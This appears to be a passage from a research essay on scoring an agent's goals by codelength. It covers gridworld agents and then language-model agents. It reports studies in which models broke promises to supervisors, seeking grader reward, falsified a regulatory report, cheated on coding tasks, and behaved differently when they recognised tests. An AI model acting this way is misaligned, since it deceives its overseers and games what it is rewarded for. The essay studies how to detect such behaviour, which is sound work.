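Brown and Young tried to predict all this from the training history with a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent as ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. A table of fitted values, the saliency matrix, sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one affects the others. Each simulated stage of training changes the ten numbers until the goal object reaches a fixed value. In the fitted model, an agent at that value reaches a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time.

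For example, suppose an agent trained only on a red cross is offered a black cross and a red diamond. With the fitted values, the equations give it a 60 per cent chance of reaching the black cross, an 11 per cent chance of reaching the red diamond, and a 29 per cent chance of reaching neither.

The measure of fit is the average divergence between predicted and observed frequencies, in nats, so lower is better. Latent policy gradients scored 0.151 on the full data, against 0.368 for uniform guessing. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted two-stage agents fairly well, scoring 0.185. A version that used only the last stage scored 0.204 on the full data, so earlier training matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as well as the full method.

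Brown and Young trained all the agents with the same network design and training algorithm, using only one random seed for each. The many related training histories partly make up for the single seeds, but the strength of a particular preference could still be due to chance in one run.

### Paying for the extra numbers

Weighted preferences fit better than a single goal partly because they have more numbers to adjust, so the score has to include the bits needed to state those numbers. In CoinRun, an observer might propose that the agent values both moving right and reaching the coin, with a weight for how much the coin counts. In the worked example, this could at best explain the three steps on which the agent went for the coin. The errors on the shifted steps would fall from seven to four, saving 16.8 bits. The second goal takes 4 bits to state, the weight about 4 more, and a word to join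 the two goals perhaps 1. The weighted hypothesis's total would then be about 8 bits shorter than that of "move right", provided that it doesn't make any other prediction worse.

The same calculation helps decide how detailed a set of preferences should be. An observer could describe the preferences of one of Brown and Young's agents with 24 scores, one per object, or with ten weights for the colours and shapes. The scores fit better, at 0.092 nats against 0.125, which saves about 0.047 bits per episode. Over all 27,600 episodes for one agent, the scores save 1,300 bits, while the 14 extra numbers take only about 100. With one episode per pair of objects, the extra numbers would take 57 bits and save about 13, so the ten weights would give the shorter total description.

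Half of log₂ n bits per parameter is only a rule of thumb, because some parameters make a hypothesis much more flexible than others do. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, illustrates this with two theories of how people choose between gambles. Both have two parameters, but one can fit a far wider range of choices. In simulations where the narrower theory was true, two standard criteria that measure complexity only by the number of parameters selected it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for Cueva's method.

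For each possible record, the method finds the highest probability that a theory could give it with the theory's numbers tuned to that record. The penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. For one choice between two objects, freely adjustable scores could make either outcome certain, so the sum is 2 and the penalty is one bit, as much as it takes to record the choice itself. With 100 choices between the same objects, the penalty is only about 3.7 bits.

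The charge also depends on the tests. If the coin is always at the far right and its weight never changes a prediction, every setting gives the same probabilities, so the sum is 1 and the weight adds nothing to the charge. Unlike stating the weight explicitly, which would still take bits, this method doesn't penalise a hypothesis for flexibility it couldn't use.

### How much the winner leaves unexplained

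Even a long list of hypotheses may not contain a good explanation. Orseau and colleagues also moved the triangle at random for 100 steps. Describing its moves took 141.6 nats with devices and 144.1 with goals, which gives devices a probability of 92 per cent. Uniform guessing takes only 138.6 nats, so neither explanation did better than guessing. Goals also did worse than guessing on the circling path, taking 37.5 nats compared with 34.7.

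Cueva found a similar result in data from an economic experiment on cooperation. Among theories that only specify which choices are allowed, the best one did better than chance on an older measure, the share of observations a theory gets right minus the share of possible outcomes it allows. But encoding the data with that theory took more space than encoding it with uniform guessing.

Since beating uniform guessing is a weak test, it's also worth knowing how well anyone could have predicted the actions. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses machine learning to estimate this limit. A theory's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive baseline that it achieves. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) gives the formula, which in bits becomes

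completeness = (baseline − hypothesis) / (baseline − best predictor).

Error size alone can be misleading. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, a leading account of how people value gambles had a mean squared error of 67 but was 95 per cent complete, because almost none of the remaining error was predictable. The best model of how people produce random-looking sequences was only 24 per cent complete.

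For a trained agent, the best predictor could be another network trained to imitate it on separate levels. The agent's own action probabilities are better still, if its network outputs them and the observer has access to it. The imitator serves only as a benchmark, so its length doesn't matter. Suppose the imitator encodes the 100 shifted steps of the worked example in 30 bits. Uniform guessing takes 200 bits and "move right" takes 51.7, so "move right" is 87 per cent complete. "Reach the coin" takes 163.5 bits, so it is 21 per cent complete.

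Latent policy gradients achieves 79 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing if the upper limit is set by the best scores fitted separately to each agent, but only 59 per cent if the limit is a perfect match to the observed frequencies. The separately fitted scores miss those frequencies by 0.092 nats, and chance variation in 100 episodes would account for only about 0.01 of that. Most of the rest must come from choices that depend on the particular pair of objects, which a single score per object cannot express.

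## Scoring the goals of language-model agents

The agents discussed so far choose from a short list of moves. A language-model agent writes messages, programs and commands to tools, often after a long passage of reasoning. To score its goals, an observer has to decide what counts as an action and needs a planner that can turn a goal like "please the user" into predicted actions. Researchers have tested several parts of such a score on language models, but the combination described here is a proposal.

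### Encoding decisions instead of wording

Suppose an agent has promised its supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. It can break the promise or report that it is stuck. If two hypotheses predict opposite choices, each with a 5 per cent error rate, the choice changes the difference between their scores by only 4.2 bits. But the text around the choice may run to 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If the hypotheses differ by an average of 0.02 bits per token on that text, the difference adds up to 20 bits, and most of it may reflect the agent's writing style.

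The observer can separate the choice from the wording by splitting the probability of the text:

P(text) = P(decision) × P(text | decision).

If every hypothesis uses the same code for the second factor, those bits cancel, as the bits for the environment did. Using the same code assumes that the wording provides no further evidence about the goal once we know the decision. If the agent breaks its promise and then hides the breach, for example, the observer should record the concealment as another decision.

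The observer must also set a rule in advance for identifying the agent's decisions from its text. A short program can check whether the agent used the forbidden tool, but subtler decisions may need a person or another language model as judge. The judge's mistakes would then look like residual errors. Refusals and garbled replies need their own categories, because leaving them out could hide a pattern of refusing whenever the agent's goal conflicts with its instructions.

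### A language model as the planner

The observer could use a second language model as the planner, giving it a goal in English and the same information and tools that the agent had. The length of the goal also counts towards the score. The observer would run the planner repeatedly and estimate each decision's probability from the share of runs that end in it. The probability that the planner assigns to its final word would not work as an estimate, because it approaches 1 once the model has finished reasoning. Arghal and colleagues therefore count actions over repeated runs of their agent.

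The observer should also add one to each count, so that no decision has a probability of zero. With 100 planner runs and two possible decisions, a decision that the planner never made has a probability of 1/102 and takes 6.7 bits to encode.

There is some evidence that models can act on an assigned goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told models to favour a particular party, and the models' choices reliably revealed which one. But models also act on priorities they weren't assigned. When the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to favour one party, early versions often went back to putting OpenAI's policies above users' requests. A model used as a planner might likewise refuse to pursue a harmful goal. It might also be much more capable than the agent.

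A planner that shares the agent's habits can hide one of the agent's goals. Arghal and colleagues' agent, for example, sometimes went out of its way for useless keys. A planner built from the same model and given only the goal of reaching the target would probably do the same. "Reach the target" would then predict the detours, and the score wouldn't reveal any attraction to keys. Shared habits can also help, because if the planner has the agent's weaknesses, clumsy actions won't count as evidence of a different goal.

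As a check, the observer could run the planner without a stated goal and credit each hypothesis only with its improvement over that baseline. The observer could also repeat the calculation with planners from other model families and test each planner on agents trained to pursue a known goal.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend or what it believes the grader rewards. These two goals predict the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, as the CoinRun goals do while the coin is at the far right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) separates the goals by changing what the model believes about the grader.

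They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a particular style of code and another party preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. For a style f, the measure is:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f.

A model that follows the grader will use f more in the first copy, so its gap will be positive. The gap will be negative for a model that follows the other party and near zero for one with a fixed habit.

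The documents had to include both preferences. In preliminary tests with only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it, so the change in behaviour did not show whom they were serving. The documents also never described a model acting on the preferences, because the trained copy might simply have imitated that model.

Højmark and colleagues used three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents.

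The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tasks, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some other tasks.

The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. To get access to a tool it needed, the agent had to promise never to use it. It broke that promise at these rates:

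| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap in another test, where the agent could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

### Checks and limits

To check that the method could identify a known goal, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

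They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. For one style on short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

The documents' contents came up more often in later checkpoints' reasoning, which could also explain the growth in the o3 gap. When the researchers kept only runs that recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly, the probability that the average gap against each party had grown was still at least 99.7 per cent. However, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's runs on each of ten tasks. The growth also remained when they compared runs with reasoning of similar length.

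A search of about 80,000 runs for signs that models doubted the documents found one, though searching written reasoning can't detect doubt that the models didn't write down. Most reported rates come from a single trained copy. Five copies trained for one setting, with an earlier recipe, had rates between 82 and 86 per cent, but any two of them shared more than 80 per cent of their documents.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The method can also miss a party that influences the model more than any of those tested, such as the people who wrote its published behaviour guidelines. On a new model, a gap of zero might mean only that the documents failed to change its behaviour. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not test broadly for this.

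### What a codelength adds to the choice rates

The rates for broken promises show that beliefs about the grader affect the model's choices, but they don't directly show which goal best summarises those choices. Codelengths can. Suppose there were exactly 300 runs behind each rate, which is close to the actual number, and average over error rates below one half. The outcomes of each checkpoint's 600 runs then take this many bits:

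| Hypothesis | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the grader rewards | 592 | 304 |
| Do what the leadership wants | 607 | 609 |
| Keep promises | 546 | 603 |
| Uniform guessing | 600 | 600 |

For the late checkpoint, "do what the grader rewards" is wrong on only 66 runs and takes about half as many bits as guessing. For the early checkpoint, the same hypothesis barely beats guessing, and "keep promises" is the better description even though the grader gap is positive. Letting the error rate for "keep promises" depend on what the grader rewards would save another 10 bits, but writing the extra clause might take about as many. The early checkpoint is therefore better described as fairly honest, with a slight sensitivity to the grader, than as weakly seeking reward.

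The table omits the goals' lengths and assumes a planner that chooses whatever the stated party wants. It also treats two separately trained copies as one agent with different beliefs. The 600 runs share a scenario, so they provide less evidence than 600 unrelated decisions would.

### Evidence from inside the network

When a goal hypothesis predicts the wrong action, the hypothesis may be wrong or the agent may have misread its situation. Arghal and colleagues looked for evidence of misreading inside GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b, as it moved towards a target on a grid written as text. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

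Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the agent's performance, so a preference for one direction is unlikely to explain its route. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it reached the target in every run. After the researchers removed the door, 75 per cent of the agent's inefficient moves still went towards the useless key.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and the resulting maps showed roughly where the agent and target were but often missed walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. These moves are consistent with an agent trying to reach the target using an inaccurate map of the grid, although some would match the decoded map by chance.

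A two-part score would treat the decoded map as part of the planner, so the map would have to improve predictions overall, not just explain mistakes. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map, so using the map everywhere would add more prediction errors than it removed. Arghal and colleagues got better results by allowing several possible positions for the agent and target. But this also counts more moves as correct, and a score would penalise the hypothesis for spreading probability over them.

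A follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), estimated the same model's beliefs and values separately. When the estimate used internal activity from after the model's reasoning, the values inferred from its choices predicted 45.2 per cent of its actions in new situations, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. A wrong prediction can therefore result from a failure to act on a correct belief, as well as from a wrong goal or a wrong map.

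Okcu and colleagues also tested what controlled the model's actions. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the action from that decision an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent. They could also predict from the model's internal activity how settled it was on an action. But when they added a direction associated with a particular action to that activity, the model produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than after a random change. An observer who found a goal inside a network would thus have a reason to add it to the hypotheses, but would still have to test its predictions.

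### Vague goals

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural tests fail when goals are vague or the situation is uncertain. If a mouse wants to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether legally owning some would satisfy it. If the mouse walks away from the cheese while a rival watches, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Goals for language models are often even vaguer. For example, "please the user" could mean doing what the user asked or saying what the user will praise.

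A two-part score penalises vagueness as well as needless detail. If the planner interprets a vague goal differently from run to run, its probabilities spread out and the agent's decisions take more bits to encode. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can still be useful in practice if people state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

Arghal and colleagues respond to the objection by comparing an agent's actions with its decoded beliefs. This helps with uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, but not with a vague goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of internal evidence too. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is only weak evidence against the grid-world probes, which use the activity of a single network rather than the weights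 of many.

### When the agent recognises a test

According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a language model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because it realises that actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found only weak links between detecting a test, acting differently and being controllable. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 per cent. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that removing a model's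 explicit reasoning about being tested can increase covert misbehaviour.

When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead of teaching it through documents, some models treated the statement as a trap and chose against the grader. With the preference in the prompt, the gap did not grow between the early and late checkpoints. Training on documents removes the statement, but the task itself can still look like a test. In one run of the promise task, the late checkpoint reasoned about what kind of evaluation it might be in.

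Observers can't simply pool data from tests with data from ordinary use, because an agent may pursue one goal when it suspects a test and another the rest of the time. Suppose the record contains 900 tests that the agent recognised and 100 ordinary sessions, and each outcome moves the score by about 4.2 bits towards the goal the agent is pursuing. The pooled score then favours the test goal by about 3,400 bits, although the other goal leads by about 425 bits in ordinary use.

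As with any mix of tests, the observer should score the two kinds of data separately, and could add a hypothesis such as "pursue one goal if this looks like a test, and the other if not". The planner would then need to predict when the agent suspects a test. A judge's rating of how artificial each task looks might work, if the observer fixed the rating method in advance. The agent's own remarks are not enough to make this prediction. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment, but warns that silence is not evidence that the model is unaware.

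Ordinary use is also imperfect evidence, because what users want, what developers intend and what a grader would reward may be the same in almost every session.
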